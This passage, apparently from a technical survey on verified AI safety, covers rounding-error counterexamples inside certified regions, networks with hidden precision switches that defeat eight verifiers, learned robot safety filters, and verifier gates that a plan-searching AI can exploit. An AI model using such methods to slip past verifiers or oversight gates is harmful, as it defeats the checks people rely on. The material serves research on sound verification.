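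Networks with several layers need a verifier. A complete verifier either proves the claim or returns an image that refutes it, but it can be very slow. An incomplete verifier uses a sound overapproximation, which is faster but leaves some true claims unproved. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) trained small networks to be easy to certify. A complete verifier certified 94.63 per cent of a set of handwritten digits at a radius of 0.1, and 44.73 per cent of a set of small colour photographs at a radius of 2/255, or two of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file.

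The certificate covers only changes that are small under the distance used to define its radius. Moving a white digit on a black background one pixel to the left changes some pixels along its edge from black to white. The distance is then 1, ten times the certified radius, although a person would hardly notice the difference. The same is true of a sticker that covers only a few pixels. The network may well give the right answer in both cases, but the certificate does not guarantee it. The certificate is also local, in the sense discussed in the section on objections, and would be equally valid if the network had misclassified the original image.

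### Counterexamples inside the certified radius

Verifiers usually treat a network as a function of exact real numbers, but computers run it in floating-point arithmetic, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits and rounds off the rest. The common 32-bit format keeps about seven significant decimal digits, so adding 1 to 16,777,216 (2²⁴) gives 16,777,216 again. A network performs millions of floating-point operations, and the rounding errors accumulate.

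Jia and Rinard used these errors to find images that the network misclassified inside a region certified by MIPVerify, a complete verifier. They started with a certified image and darkened it until reducing its brightness by less than one part in ten million more would have made certification fail. They then used the verifier to find the image within the radius where the correct answer's lead was smallest. Finally, they made random changes of up to 0.0000002 to its pixels, staying within the certified region, until rounding errors changed the network's answer.

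They tried this on 32 images from each of the two data sets, with five ways of computing the same network, and succeeded in 82 of the 320 cases.

| How the machine computes the network | Digits (of 32) | Photographs (of 32) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary processor, matrix multiplication | 2 | 16 |
| Ordinary processor, default method | 3 | 12 |
| Graphics processor, matrix multiplication | 1 | 7 |
| Graphics processor, standard convolution | 3 | 6 |
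| Graphics processor, Winograd convolution | 7 | 25 |

The Winograd method is faster than the others but has larger rounding errors, and it failed most often. The rows also differ, so a test on one machine is not enough to show that a certified network is safe on another.

These failures all occurred where the margin was close to zero. The search always worked when the lead on the actual machine was below 0.00000083 and never worked above 0.00032. In the example with a lead of 2.4, a rounding error of 0.001 would reduce the safe radius from 0.12 to 0.11995, a loss of 0.04 per cent. The developer could still guarantee a radius of 0.11, but not 0.12.

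Darkening also moved the images away from the original photographs, so the counterexamples lay outside the radius certified for the originals. However, *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (2022) reports a counterexample within the certified radius of an unaltered test image, so natural images are not necessarily safe.

CROWN, an incomplete verifier, did better in part of the experiment because it uses an overapproximation, which makes it more conservative. It certified none of the darkened digits and 29 of the 32 original ones, missing three that MIPVerify certified. Being conservative also kept it from certifying the cases in which rounding mattered, but only by accident. When Jia and Rinard designed a network specifically to defeat CROWN, they found misclassified images inside the region CROWN had certified on all five implementations. They could also multiply the network's final scores by ten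 million, which made a tiny rounding error look like an ordinary difference between two classes.

### Sound rounding and its cost

A margin can absorb rounding error only if the verifier has a proved bound on that error for the network in question. Jia and Rinard warn that certifying a radius of 0.1 and claiming only 0.09999 provides no guarantee. The verifier's own calculations also contain rounding errors, and nobody has shown that the difference of 0.00001 covers them. In one earlier test on networks from which researchers had removed some connections, MIPVerify returned values that were not numbers.

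Sound rounding provides such a bound. The verifier keeps a lower and an upper limit for every intermediate result. It rounds lower limits down and upper limits up when they have too many digits, so the true value stays between them. If the lead's lower limit is still positive, the certificate is valid despite the rounding. Some incomplete verifiers already worked this way in 2020, and Jia and Rinard thought complete verifiers could do the same with a suitably conservative solver.

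The intervals widen with each operation, so the verifier can no longer certify some safe images. The bound also applies only to the calculation method the verifier analysed. Switching to Winograd convolution, or to a chip that keeps fewer digits, can invalidate the certificate or require a new analysis. Developers must therefore give up some of the fastest ways of running a network or have each one analysed. Jia and Rinard recommend that a sound verifier specify which implementations its results cover.

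An alternative is to do the entire calculation in exact arithmetic. Jia and Rinard doubt that this would be fast enough. It would also be valid only if the deployed network used exact arithmetic too, and they knew of no deep-learning library that offered it.

They also suggest eliminating rounding errors by restricting the numbers the network can use. If every weight is a multiple of one fixed step and every activation a multiple of another, the correct result of each multiplication and addition is a multiple of the two steps' product. Suppose this product is 0.01 and the machine's error is always below 0.005. Rounding the result to the nearest 0.01 then recovers the correct value exactly. The error bound can be very loose, as long as it is less than half the spacing. However, the developer has to train a coarser network, and researchers have studied training and verification for such networks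 less thoroughly.

### Networks that detect the machine they run on

Even sound rounding does not guarantee a correct verdict if the verifier does not account for how the deployed machine will carry out the calculation. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) demonstrated this with a network for handwritten digits that contains a hidden switch, a single neuron that computes 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴. The result is 0 in 32-bit arithmetic and 1 in 64-bit arithmetic, and the rest of the network uses it to give normal answers in one case and wrong ones in the other.

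One version of the network classified 98.11 per cent of the test images correctly in 64-bit arithmetic, and a verifier that also calculated in 64 bits found nothing wrong with it. In 32-bit arithmetic, the same network classified only 0.11 per cent correctly, so its failures were not confined to images near the edge of a certified region.

Other switches detect the order in which the machine adds numbers. Suppose a neuron using 64-bit floating-point arithmetic adds 512 ones, then adds 2⁵³ and subtracts it. Every intermediate result is exact, so a verifier that follows this order concludes that the answer can only be 512. If the machine starts with 2⁵³ instead, adding 1 leaves the total unchanged all 512 times, and subtracting 2⁵³ leaves 0. Szász and colleagues prove that the usual methods of sound rounding cannot cover every order in general.

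They tested eight leading verifiers on the first 100 test images, using switches of increasing difficulty.

| What triggers the wrong answers | Verifiers that detected the problem (of 8) |
|---|---|
| A different number of digits | 0 |
| A different order of addition, easy version | 8 |
| A different order of addition, harder version | 4 |
| A different order of addition, hardest version | 0 |

Four verifiers detected the harder version, but Szász and colleagues attribute this to luck, because nothing in the verifiers' design ensures detection. None of the machines the researchers tested triggered the hardest version. Ordinary changes in use did affect the easy version. On a graphics processor running the PyTorch library, it classified 0.11 per cent of images correctly when it received them one at a time and 98.11 per cent in groups of ten.

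A network is unlikely to develop such a switch by accident, because the switch needs enormous weights that cancel exactly. The attack mainly threatens people who rely on a verifier's approval when accepting a network from an untrusted supplier. Honest developers still face some risk. Szász and colleagues cite another 2025 study in which researchers caused misclassifications just by changing the order of operations.

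Szász and colleagues think finding the exact worst order is probably too slow for large sums. A standard result in numerical analysis gives a cruder bound that is easy to calculate. The error in adding n numbers, in any order, is at most about n × u × S, where S is the sum of their absolute values and u is the largest relative error of one rounding. In 32-bit arithmetic, u is about 0.00000006, so for 1,000 numbers whose absolute values add up to 100, the error is at most about 0.006. For the neuron with 512 ones, the bound is over 1,000, so a verifier that used it would not certify the network. But the bound is often far too pessimistic for ordinary networks, especially after many layers, and using it still requires knowing which value of u applies to the machine.

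Szász and colleagues expect that a verifier for deployed networks will have to make strong assumptions about the machine, such as a fixed order of operations and a known number of digits. If these assumptions hold, sound rounding works as intended. Their paper does not propose such a verifier.

### Errors with a size and errors without one

Once the method of calculation is known, rounding error has a unit, a verifier can bound it, and a developer can leave room for it, as with the error in a braking distance. Some software assumptions are similar. The three resource-limit bugs in Verdi appeared when a replica had missed about 200, 2,500 and 500,000 requests, so each limit is a tolerance measured in requests. An operator who knew the first limit could have restarted a replica before it missed that many.

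| Assumption | Unit | Tolerated error |
|---|---|---|
| The network's scores are exact | Score | The smallest lead within the radius |
| The list of missed updates fits in memory (Verdi) | Requests | About 500,000 |
| The network never loses a packet (Chapar) | Packets | 0 |
| The machine adds numbers in the verifier's order | None | Undefined |
| The specification contains every requirement (IronFleet) | None | Undefined |

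For Chapar, ĥ is zero because a single lost packet can break the guarantee. This figure is correct, but it does not help an engineer compare a design that runs on a cable losing one packet a year with one that runs on a poor wireless connection, because ĥ is zero for both. Neither a wrong order of addition nor an omission from a specification can be measured in any sensible unit.

If engineers know how often an assumption fails, they can add that probability to the risk bound they have proved. Suppose a proof shows that the annual probability of a collision is at most 0.004 as long as the hardware works, and the regulator permits 0.01. The annual probability of a hardware fault can then be as high as 0.006, even if every fault causes a collision. Engineers can use this method for memory errors caused by cosmic rays because the rate of those errors can be measured. But there is no comparable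 record for the chance that a new specification omits something important.

When the error in an assumption can't be measured as a distance or a rate, developers can list the assumption, as seL4's developers do, and then test it or remove the need for it. Fonseca and colleagues tested specifications by deliberately breaking the program and checking whether verification still succeeded, which exposed the gap in IronFleet. The seL4 developers no longer need to trust the compiler on some processors because they verify its output. For a neural network, a program could calculate 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ when it starts and exit if the result differed from the one the verifier assumed. This check would catch arithmetic done at the wrong precision, but not a later change in the order of addition caused by a larger batch of images.

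## A robot safety filter built on a learned world model

A robot that has learned a model of its surroundings from video cannot test the model before it moves. The model's errors appear only when something happens that it did not predict. Some recent safety filters measure these errors during operation and intervene earlier as they grow, much like the run-time monitors proposed for Guaranteed Safe AI.

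### How the filter works

A latent safety filter sits between a robot's ordinary controller, which tries to do the task, and its motors. One neural network, the encoder, compresses the camera images into a list of numbers called the latent state, z. Another network predicts how z will change if the robot takes a given action. Before each action, the filter either allows the controller's proposed action or hands control to a backup policy designed only to avoid failure.

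The decision depends on a learned value, V. Developers label recorded images as failures or not and train a classifier ℓ(z), which is positive in acceptable states and negative in failures. They then use reinforcement learning inside the world model to find a V that satisfies

V(z) = min { ℓ(z), max over actions of the expected V(z′) },

where z′ is the predicted next state. Seo and Bajcsy (2026), in *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models*, describe this as the standard construction. If V is positive, the robot has not failed and has some way to go on avoiding failure. If V is zero or negative, failure is unavoidable whatever the robot does. A vase that has tilted past its balance point has a negative V even though it has not yet hit the table. The filter intervenes when V for the predicted next state drops below a threshold.

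Since V comes from imagined runs, it inherits the world model's errors. Cao and Bansal (2026) demonstrate this in *When World Models Lie* with a simulated car that has learned from images to drive around obstacles. They add a slippery zone, absent from the training data, where the car moves 1.5 times as fast. Its maximum rate of turning stays the same, so its tightest circle is 1.5 times as wide. V is therefore positive in some positions where the car could avoid an obstacle at its usual speed but can't at its actual speed. LatentSafe, a filter that uses V without correction, let the car hit an obstacle.

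### Why ensemble disagreement stayed low

A common way to detect such errors is to train several copies of the prediction network and measure how much their predictions differ. The predictions are usually similar where the copies had plenty of training data and diverge elsewhere. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) introduced UNISafe, which treats a state as unsafe if the difference exceeds a calibrated threshold. In Cao and Bansal's test, the difference hardly changed when the car entered the slippery zone, and it stayed below the threshold until the crash. All the copies had learned from recordings in which the car moved at its normal speed, so they made the same wrong prediction.

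Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026), in *Biased Dreams*, found another reason not to rely on disagreement. They trained five predictors for each of several simulated robots and had the world models predict 50 steps ahead. From unfamiliar starting points, the predicted runs tended to drift back towards familiar latent states, where the predictors agreed, while the real system went somewhere else. Disagreement therefore fell while the error remained large. In models that work directly with joint positions and speeds, predictions became unstable and disagreement grew, which at least gives a warning. The evidence for the drift comes partly from plots of selected runs, and Berger and colleagues present it as an observation, not a general law. *The Posterior–Prior Epistemic Gap* reports that, in a driving simulator, disagreement was no better than chance at flagging obstacles that had vanished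 from a model's predictions.

*Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai, 2026) presents another filter, ACoFi. It compares the estimated value of an action with a new estimate calculated one step later, and raises its threshold if the first was too optimistic. In the slippery zone, the difference between the two estimates stayed at zero for several steps. Both came from a value function trained on the same wrong model, so they could agree and still be wrong about the car.

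### An uncertainty radius from observed errors

Cao and Bansal's filter compares predictions with observations instead. The world model predicts the next latent state, the robot acts, and the encoder computes a latent state from the new image. The size of the difference between the two states is the model error for that step. This error rose sharply when the car entered the slippery zone.

The filter converts recent errors into an uncertainty radius by adaptive conformal inference, a method that adjusts a prediction set according to how often it has missed. The radius at step t is the (1 − αₜ) quantile of recent errors, so αₜ = 0.1 gives a radius that contains 90 per cent of them. After each step, the filter updates αₜ:

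αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + λ(α − missₜ).

Here α is the target miss rate, λ is the step size, and missₜ is 1 if the latest error exceeded the radius and 0 otherwise. If α = 0.1 and λ = 0.05, each miss lowers αₜ by 0.045 and each step without a miss raises it by 0.005, so the changes cancel out when one step in ten is a miss. Starting from 0.1, three misses in a row push αₜ below zero. The method then sets an unlimited radius, which the filter replaces with a fixed cap.

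For each proposed action, the filter searches for the lowest V within the radius around the predicted next state. If the lowest V is below the threshold, the backup policy takes over. The sets form an info-gap model centred on the prediction, but their radius depends on how wrong recent predictions were. If the predictions are accurate, the radius is small and the filter rarely intervenes unnecessarily. In the slippery zone, the radius grew, the lowest V fell, and the backup policy steered the car away from the obstacle.

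### Tests on a robot arm

Cao and Bansal also tested the filters on a simulated arm that had to put a globe on a shelf without knocking over a vase. The world model learned from 3,000 scripted runs, 1,286 of which failed. Without deliberate changes to the conditions, their filter had the fewest failures and succeeded about as often as the others. They then made the model wrong on purpose by changing its time step from 0.1 seconds to 0.05 or 0.2, or by giving it images that were two or four steps old. With these errors, their filter had the highest success rate and far fewer failures than LatentSafe or ACoFi.

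UNISafe had even fewer failures under these changes, but it often left the task unfinished. Disagreement was high in many states of this more complicated task, so UNISafe kept switching to the backup policy, and the arm stalled. Cao and Bansal's filter also left more tasks unfinished than before, partly because the ordinary controller had never learned to resume after an interruption.

A real robot arm had to throw a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. Cao and Bansal replayed 20 successful and 20 failed recordings with each of the four filters under each of three conditions, 480 runs in all. Under normal conditions, all the filters prevented many failures. They differed more when the arm jerked the tomato out of the pan or when the images were ten steps (two-thirds of a second) old.

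| Filter | Signal used to detect model error | Simulated car in slippery zone | Real arm, sudden jerk | Real arm, delayed images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LatentSafe | None | Crashed | Prevented few failures | At most half as many rescues as the best filter |
| ACoFi | Consistency of the learned value | Crashed | Prevented few failures | At most half as many rescues as the best filter |
| UNISafe | Disagreement between predictors | Crashed | Prevented many failures | At most half as many rescues as the best filter |
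| Cao and Bansal | Observed prediction error | Avoided the obstacle | Prevented many failures | Most rescues |

UNISafe handled the jerk well because the action was unfamiliar. Its disagreement stayed low when old images no longer matched the arm's movements, which may be because the images looked normal. The hardware test replayed actions that did not respond to the filter, so it could not show whether UNISafe would have stalled as it did in simulation. Cao and Bansal's filter took about 40 milliseconds per step because it had to search for the worst value, compared with 17 or 18 for the others, but the robot had 67 milliseconds available.

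### What the coverage theorem guarantees

Cao and Bansal prove a bound on how often the model error exceeds the radius. For a run of T steps, with probability at least 1 − α_cal,

share of steps with an error outside the radius ≤ α + α_traj + r_T.

The trajectory tolerance, α_traj, is the share of steps on which the designer allows the error to exceed the cap. The last term allows for short runs. With α₁ as the initial value of αₜ, it is

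r_T = (max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + λ) / (λT).

Suppose the target miss rate and α₁ are both 0.1, the trajectory tolerance and step size are both 0.05, and the run has 200 steps. Then r_T = (0.9 + 0.05)/(0.05 × 200) = 0.095, and the bound is 0.1 + 0.05 + 0.095 = 0.245. The error may therefore exceed the radius on up to 24.5 per cent of steps, or 49 of the 200.

Part of this allowance is avoidable, because the formula for r_T limits deviations from the target in both directions and only an excess of misses matters for safety. Since αₜ never falls below −λ, the same argument limits the excess to (α₁ + λ)/(λT) = 0.015, which reduces the total to 16.5 per cent. The hardware test used looser settings than this example, with α_traj and α_cal both at 0.25 and α at 0.2. Even for a very long run, the theorem therefore guarantees only that, with 75 per cent probability, at most 45 per cent of errors are outside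 the radius.

The theorem does not limit how often the robot crashes. An error outside the radius may be harmless when the robot is far from any obstacle, but one at the wrong moment can cause a crash. The theorem also allows these errors to cluster. A trajectory tolerance of 0.05 allows errors outside the radius on 10 of the 200 steps, and if each step takes a tenth of a second, all 10 could fall in the last second before a collision. Even when the error is inside the radius, V may be wrong about which states are dangerous, because it is also learned. Cao and Bansal state that their method provides no formal safety guarantee.

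### The cap as a choice of tolerated error

Without a cap, a few misses in a row would make the radius unlimited. The worst state inside it would then always be a failure, and the backup policy would take over no matter what the controller proposed. The cap is therefore the largest model error the filter allows for.

Cao and Bansal set the error cap with calibration runs that they kept out of training. In the simulated arm test, α_traj was 0.1, so for each of 100 runs they found the level that the error exceeded on no more than 10 per cent of steps. With α_cal = 0.05, the standard conformal rule takes the 96th smallest of these 100 levels as the cap. If a new run is equally likely to have any rank among the 101, its level is no higher than the cap with probability at least 96/101, or just over 95 per cent. The number of calibration runs limits the confidence this method can provide. The 30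 runs in the hardware test support at most 30/31, or 96.8 per cent, and a developer who wanted 99.9 per cent would need 999 runs.

A higher cap covers larger errors but makes the robot more cautious. Seo and Bajcsy measured this trade-off for LUCID, a filter that allows for a worst case during training and keeps its radius fixed during operation. They tested it on another simulated car, whose unsafe states they could calculate exactly. The disturbance could reverse the steering at any step in one version and push the car sideways or along its path in the other. They compared the calibrated radius with radii half and twice as large.

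| Radius | Reversed steering: unsafe states missed | Reversed steering: safe states rejected | Pushes: unsafe states missed | Pushes: safe states rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 13.6% | 1.1% | 27.1% | 0.1% |
| Calibrated | 4.6% | 3.7% | 6.6% | 2.3% |
| Double | 2.2% | 12.6% | 0.7% | 73.3% |

For the car that could be pushed, doubling the radius let the filter catch most of the dangers it had still missed, but the filter then rejected nearly three-quarters of the safe states.

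The way the filter measures distance matters as much as the radius. LUCID uses a statistical measure of how far one predicted distribution is from another. Seo and Bajcsy replaced it with straight-line distance between latent states and recalibrated the radius. With reversed steering, the filter then rejected 79 per cent of safe states, and with pushes it missed 25 per cent of unsafe ones. The distance between two latent states doesn't reliably reflect how different the scenes they describe are. Cao and Bansal's caps of 2.0 for the simulated arm and 4.5 for the real one are also distances between latent states, so they can't be converted to centimetres or newtons, and the higher cap doesn't mean that the real arm tolerated more than twice as much error.

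### Runs unlike the calibration runs

The terms α and r_T in the theorem hold for any sequence of errors, even when conditions change. Only the cap depends on the calibration runs. It requires the new run to be exchangeable with them, meaning that every ordering of the runs, old and new, is equally likely. A slippery floor that appears only after calibration breaks this condition. Cao and Bansal point out that the filter itself can also break it, because the backup policy may produce movements that no calibration run contained.

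Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, prove a limit on how much coverage such a change can cost. Let Z be the sequence of n calibration runs followed by the new run, and let Zⁱ be the same sequence with the new run and run i swapped. For ordinary conformal prediction,

loss of coverage ≤ (1/(n + 1)) × the sum over i of d(Z, Zⁱ),

where d is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event. If the runs are exchangeable, swapping them changes nothing and the loss is zero. If they are independent, and the new run's distribution is at distance δ from that of every calibration run, each term is at most 2δ − δ².

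Suppose one new run in 20 takes place on a kind of floor that the calibration runs never included, so δ is at most 0.05. With 100 calibration runs, coverage can fall by at most 9.7 percentage points, from 95 per cent to 85.3 per cent. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) restates a simpler bound for calibration runs that all come from a single distribution, as they do here. This bound limits the loss of coverage to δ, so coverage stays at 90 per cent or more. The robustness formula then applies with a sensitivity of 1. If the designer accepts a 15 per cent chance that a run breaks the cap's condition, and the calibrated chance is 5 per cent, the filter tolerates a shift of 0.15 − 0.05 = 0.10.

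This number is hard to use in practice because nobody can estimate the total variation distance reliably without knowing the two distributions. Barber and colleagues show that the bound also holds when the distance is measured on the prediction errors alone, which may make it smaller. New wallpaper, for example, would not weaken the guarantee if it left the errors unchanged. *On a Probability Inequality for Order Statistics* (2026) replaces total variation with a distance that is often much smaller, and gives a case in which the older bound supports no guarantee but the new one still supports 90 per cent coverage. Neither bound helps much if every new run crosses a slippery zone that pushes errors far above anything seen in calibration. The distance could then be close to 1, and coverage could disappear.

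Barber and colleagues also show that giving older data less weight reduces the loss of coverage when conditions drift gradually, and that fixed weights do not reduce coverage if there is no drift. This weighting would suit a robot whose joints wear over several months, but not one that encounters an oil spill for the first time.

### Errors that the encoder hides

The filter measures model error by comparing the model's prediction with the encoder's output for the new image. If the encoder leaves something out, it is missing from both, and the measured error can be zero while the robot heads for a collision.

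*Latent Safety Filters* (Mootz, Nili Ahmadabadi and Akhavian, 2026) gives an example with a pole balanced on a cart, which must stay within 2 metres of the centre of its track. The encoder keeps the pole's angle and how fast it is turning, but not the cart's position or speed. In one run, the cart starts at rest in the centre; in the other, it starts 1.5 metres from the centre, moving at 0.5 metres per second. The latent states, commands and prediction errors are identical in both runs, yet one cart leaves the track after 9.0 seconds and the other after 1.8, at opposite ends. No monitor that uses only the latent states and commands can distinguish the two runs.

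When the hidden quantities settle down by themselves instead of growing, Mootz and colleagues prove that the true safety margin stays above

−(Lγ/κ + D).

γ is the largest error of the latent model, L is how steeply the filter's safety function changes with the latent state, and κ is how fast the filter allows the margin to shrink. D is the largest drop in true safety between states that share a latent state. Observing prediction errors gives information about γ but not about D. In a test with 30 pairs of learned encoders, adding a training objective that made the cart's position recoverable cut the median estimate of D from 0.80 to 0.03. The latent model's error was, if anything, slightly larger for the encoders trained with this objective, so a designer who chose the encoder with the smallest prediction error could easily have picked the wrong one.

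An encoder can also discard something plainly visible. In *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026) put a block in a maze through which a controller steered a ball. They calibrated a filter to accept at most 2 per cent of dangerous actions, and it accepted 1.8 per cent. But the world model's encoder had discarded information about the block, and the filter accepted 15.3 per cent of the actions that were dangerous only because of the block. A separate encoder that learned only from safety labels reduced this to 2.9 per cent, and also reduced the share of safe actions that the filter refused from 30 to 16 per cent.

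### When the warning comes too late

If the encoder does register the error, the robot still needs enough time to stop. Suppose a robot is rolling towards a wall at 1 metre per second and can brake at 1 m/s², so it needs half a metre to stop. On a slippery patch, it moves at 1.5 metres per second and needs 1.125 metres, even if its brakes work as well as before. If the filter takes three steps of 0.1 seconds to respond, the robot travels another 0.45 metres before it starts to brake. If the patch begins 2 metres from the wall, the robot stops with 0.425 metres to spare. If the patch begins 1 metre from the wall, the robot hits the wall at about 1.1 metres per second, and would still hit it at 0.5 metres per second if the filter responded instantly. The monitor can't react until it has seen at least one wrong prediction, so only a margin that the designer allowed in advance could prevent this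 collision.

The backup policy must also work under the conditions that made the model wrong. In Seo and Bajcsy's simulation of an arm sliding one block onto another, with varying friction and mass, a filter that relied on average predictions intervened too late and with the wrong movements. With one of the controllers, 82 per cent of the runs in which this filter intervened still failed. LUCID, which accounted for the worst plausible movement of the block, reduced this to 20 per cent. On a real arm that served a fried egg from spatulas with different surfaces, it reduced failures from 44 to 13 per cent. LUCID allows for such errors before the first one occurs, but only if they fall within the radius established in its calibration runs.

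## Long plans checked against a world model

The filters in the previous section check one action at a time. In the central proposal of Guaranteed Safe AI, an AI system submits an entire plan, such as a week's schedule for a power grid, and nobody carries it out until a verifier proves it safe in the world model. Dalrymple and colleagues describe the verifier as a gate. Only approved output reaches the world, so the AI system behind the gate doesn't have to be interpretable.

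The world model has more chances to be wrong about a longer plan. The AI system also chooses which plans to submit, and a search for plans that pass the check can find the ones the model gets wrong.

### Error per step and the length of the plan

Dalrymple and colleagues give a formula for the effect of length in a footnote. Suppose that a plan has n steps, that the verifier has proved it safe in the world model, and that the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step. They conclude that the plan will be safe in the real world with probability at least

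(1 − ε)ⁿ.

The formula multiplies together the chances of getting through each step without an error. This is valid even if the errors are not independent, as long as ε is an upper bound on the probability of an error at each step given everything that has happened before it.

A limit on each step's unconditional chance of failure gives a weaker guarantee. Suppose a machine will run for 100 steps and has a defective part that will break at one of them, each equally likely. A breakdown is certain, but at the start, the chance that it happens at any particular step is 1 per cent, so the formula would give a 37 per cent chance of no breakdown. The chance of a breakdown is 2 per cent at the 51st step and 100 per cent at the last, given that the part has lasted that long. Unconditional limits of ε on each of n steps guarantee only a 1 − nε chance of no breakdown, which is zero here.

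For strict requirements, the two formulas give almost the same tolerance. If the plan must be safe with 99 per cent probability, the first allows an ε of 1 − 0.99^(1/n) and the second allows 0.01/n, which is about half a per cent lower. The table gives the result for a robot that takes ten steps a second.

| Steps in the plan | Duration | Tolerated ε | Error-free testing needed to support it |
|---|---|---|---|
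| 100 | 10 seconds | 10⁻⁴ | 50 minutes |
| 1,000 | 100 seconds | 10⁻⁵ | 8 hours |
| 1,000,000 | 28 hours | 10⁻⁸ | 347 days |

The last column uses the standard statistical rule that if N independent trials produce no errors, the error rate is below 3/N with 95 per cent confidence. Developers who rely on testing alone therefore have to run the system without error for about 300 times the length of the plan, in the conditions the plan will face.

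Dividing the plan into smaller steps doesn't change how many model errors it can tolerate over a given time. If the robot takes 20 smaller steps a second, n doubles and the tolerated ε halves, so the 28-hour plan still tolerates about one model error in 116 days of operation.

The formula is pessimistic in that it counts every error as a failure. If the system recovers from nine errors in ten and returns to a state the proof covers, ε can be about ten times as large.

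### Models that predict probabilities

The footnote does not define what it means for a model to be wrong at a step. If a model predicts a single next state, it is wrong when any other state occurs. But if it predicts a 30 per cent chance that a pedestrian will step off the kerb, neither outcome shows that the prediction was wrong.

One solution is to compare probabilities using the total variation distance from the previous section. Let ε be the largest distance between the model's distribution over next states and the true one, in any situation that could arise.

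The model's error can build up with each step of a plan. If the distributions of the model and the real system are within ε of each other, we can pair their random outcomes so that they match with probability at least 1 − ε. If they match at the first step, we can do the same at the second, so after n steps the two have followed the same path with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. The probability of a collision within those n steps can therefore differ between the model and reality by at most 1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ, which is never more than nε.

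*On the Relationship between Bisimulation and Trace Equivalence* (Bian and Abate, 2017) proves this for systems that move at random between states with labels such as "safe" or "collision". It also shows that no smaller bound holds in general, using an example in which harm never occurs in one system and occurs with probability ε at each step in the other.

If the model predicts a failure probability of p̃, the true probability is thus at most p̃ + nε. Setting this equal to the permitted limit L gives the robustness:

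ĥ = (L − p̃) / n.

The tolerable ε is again the margin divided by the sensitivity, which here is the length of the plan. Suppose a robot can cross a busy hall in 100 steps with a predicted failure probability of 0.005, or take an empty corridor in 400 steps with a predicted failure probability of 0.001. If the limit is 0.01, the hall tolerates an ε of 0.00005 and the corridor only 0.0000225, so the hall is more robust even though its predicted risk is five times as high. If the limit is 0.006, the hall tolerates 0.00001 and the corridor 0.0000125, so the corridor is more robust.

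The real discrepancy can be much smaller than nε. Bian and Abate used a simplified weather model to calculate the probability of two consecutive rainy days within the next three. Their error bound was 0.003, but their result differed from the exact probability by about 0.0004.

The bound depends on measuring ε in the right way. Suppose 101 states lead to harm with probabilities of 0 per cent, 1 per cent, 2 per cent and so on up to 100 per cent, so that each state is within 0.01 of its neighbours. A looser definition of closeness, which Bian and Abate found in earlier work, lets an analyst treat all these states as one group and check only that the model and the real system are equally likely to enter it. The model could then enter the state with no chance of harm while the real system enters the state where harm is certain. A plan with no predicted risk would be certain to cause harm within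 two steps, even though the measured error was at most 0.01.

A distance that gives less weight to later steps can also hide the problem. *Comparing Labeled Markov Chains* (2025) applies the same bound to such a distance. With weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, a per-step error of 0.01 produces a total distance below 0.02 however long the system runs. But the tenth step has a weight below 1/1000, so this total is almost no evidence about a plan with a million steps.

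### Approving one short period at a time

Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that developers could deploy a system for a limited period. If the verifier has not approved it again by the end, the system shuts down or switches to a safe mode. Each proof then covers fewer steps, which makes it easier to find.

Proving safety over shorter periods does not by itself reduce the total risk. If ε is 10⁻⁴, a period of 100 steps has a 99 per cent chance of being safe. After 10,000 such periods the system has taken a million steps, and the chance that every period was safe is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, which is effectively zero, the same as for a single plan of a million steps.

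Splitting a long plan into periods does help if someone checks the model between periods and acts on the result. Suppose each step has a one-in-a-million chance of a change in the world that makes the model permanently wrong. Once the model is wrong, each period of 100 steps has a 10 per cent chance of causing harm. Over a million steps, the chance of such a change is 63 per cent, and without checks, harm almost always follows it. If a check at the end of each period detects a wrong model nine times in ten and stops the system, the overall chance of harm is about 7 per cent.

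With periods of ten steps and an equally good check, it would be about 0.7 per cent. But a check based on only ten new observations will usually be less reliable than one based on 100.

### Plans that a search selects

Developers often estimate a model's error by averaging over a sample of ordinary situations. This average can be very misleading if a planner then searches for plans that pass a check against the model.

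Suppose a verifier wrongly passes one unsafe plan in 10,000, and its errors are independent. If a planner submits 10,000 unsafe plans, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁴)^10,000, or 63 per cent. With 100 unsafe plans it would be 1 per cent, and with 100,000 it would be over 99.99 per cent. To reduce the chance to 1 per cent for 10,000 unsafe plans, the verifier could wrongly pass only about one unsafe plan in a million.

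The result depends heavily on the errors being independent. The chance that at least one unsafe plan passes could be as low as one in 10,000 if all the errors came from one shared flaw, but it would be 100% if no two errors ever occurred together. A planner that has learned where the verifier is weak could beat these figures, because it would not have to search at random.

The proportion of approved plans that are unsafe also depends on how rare safe plans are. Suppose that safe plans always pass and that the planner submits candidates until one passes. If one candidate in 1,000 is safe, about 9 per cent of approved plans are unsafe. For a harder task in which only one in 100,000 is safe, the proportion rises to about 91 per cent, even with an equally accurate verifier.

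Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found this effect in AI-written programs. They had language models write programs repeatedly until one passed a set of tests, then ran the successful programs through a more thorough set. Weaker models more often produced programs that passed the first set and failed the second. More attempts could not fix this, because the first tests would still miss the same errors. When the researchers penalised wrong programs, the best number of attempts was often below ten, and sometimes zero.

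Stroebl and colleagues treat proof checkers as an exception, because a correct checker never accepts a false proof. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple similarly prefers proofs to tests because a program can pass tests by exploiting gaps between them, but a proof has to cover every case. When a plan acts on the physical world, however, the proof covers only the cases in the model. A correct checker will still approve a harmful plan if the model wrongly predicts that it is harmless.

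*A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* (Tian, Wen and Li, 2026) measured how often a planner finds such errors in published world models that predict the consequences of actions from images. A common planner samples 300 action sequences, keeps the 30 with the best predicted results, samples new sequences around those, and repeats. Tian and colleagues stopped it after every round and tried the current plan in a simulator.

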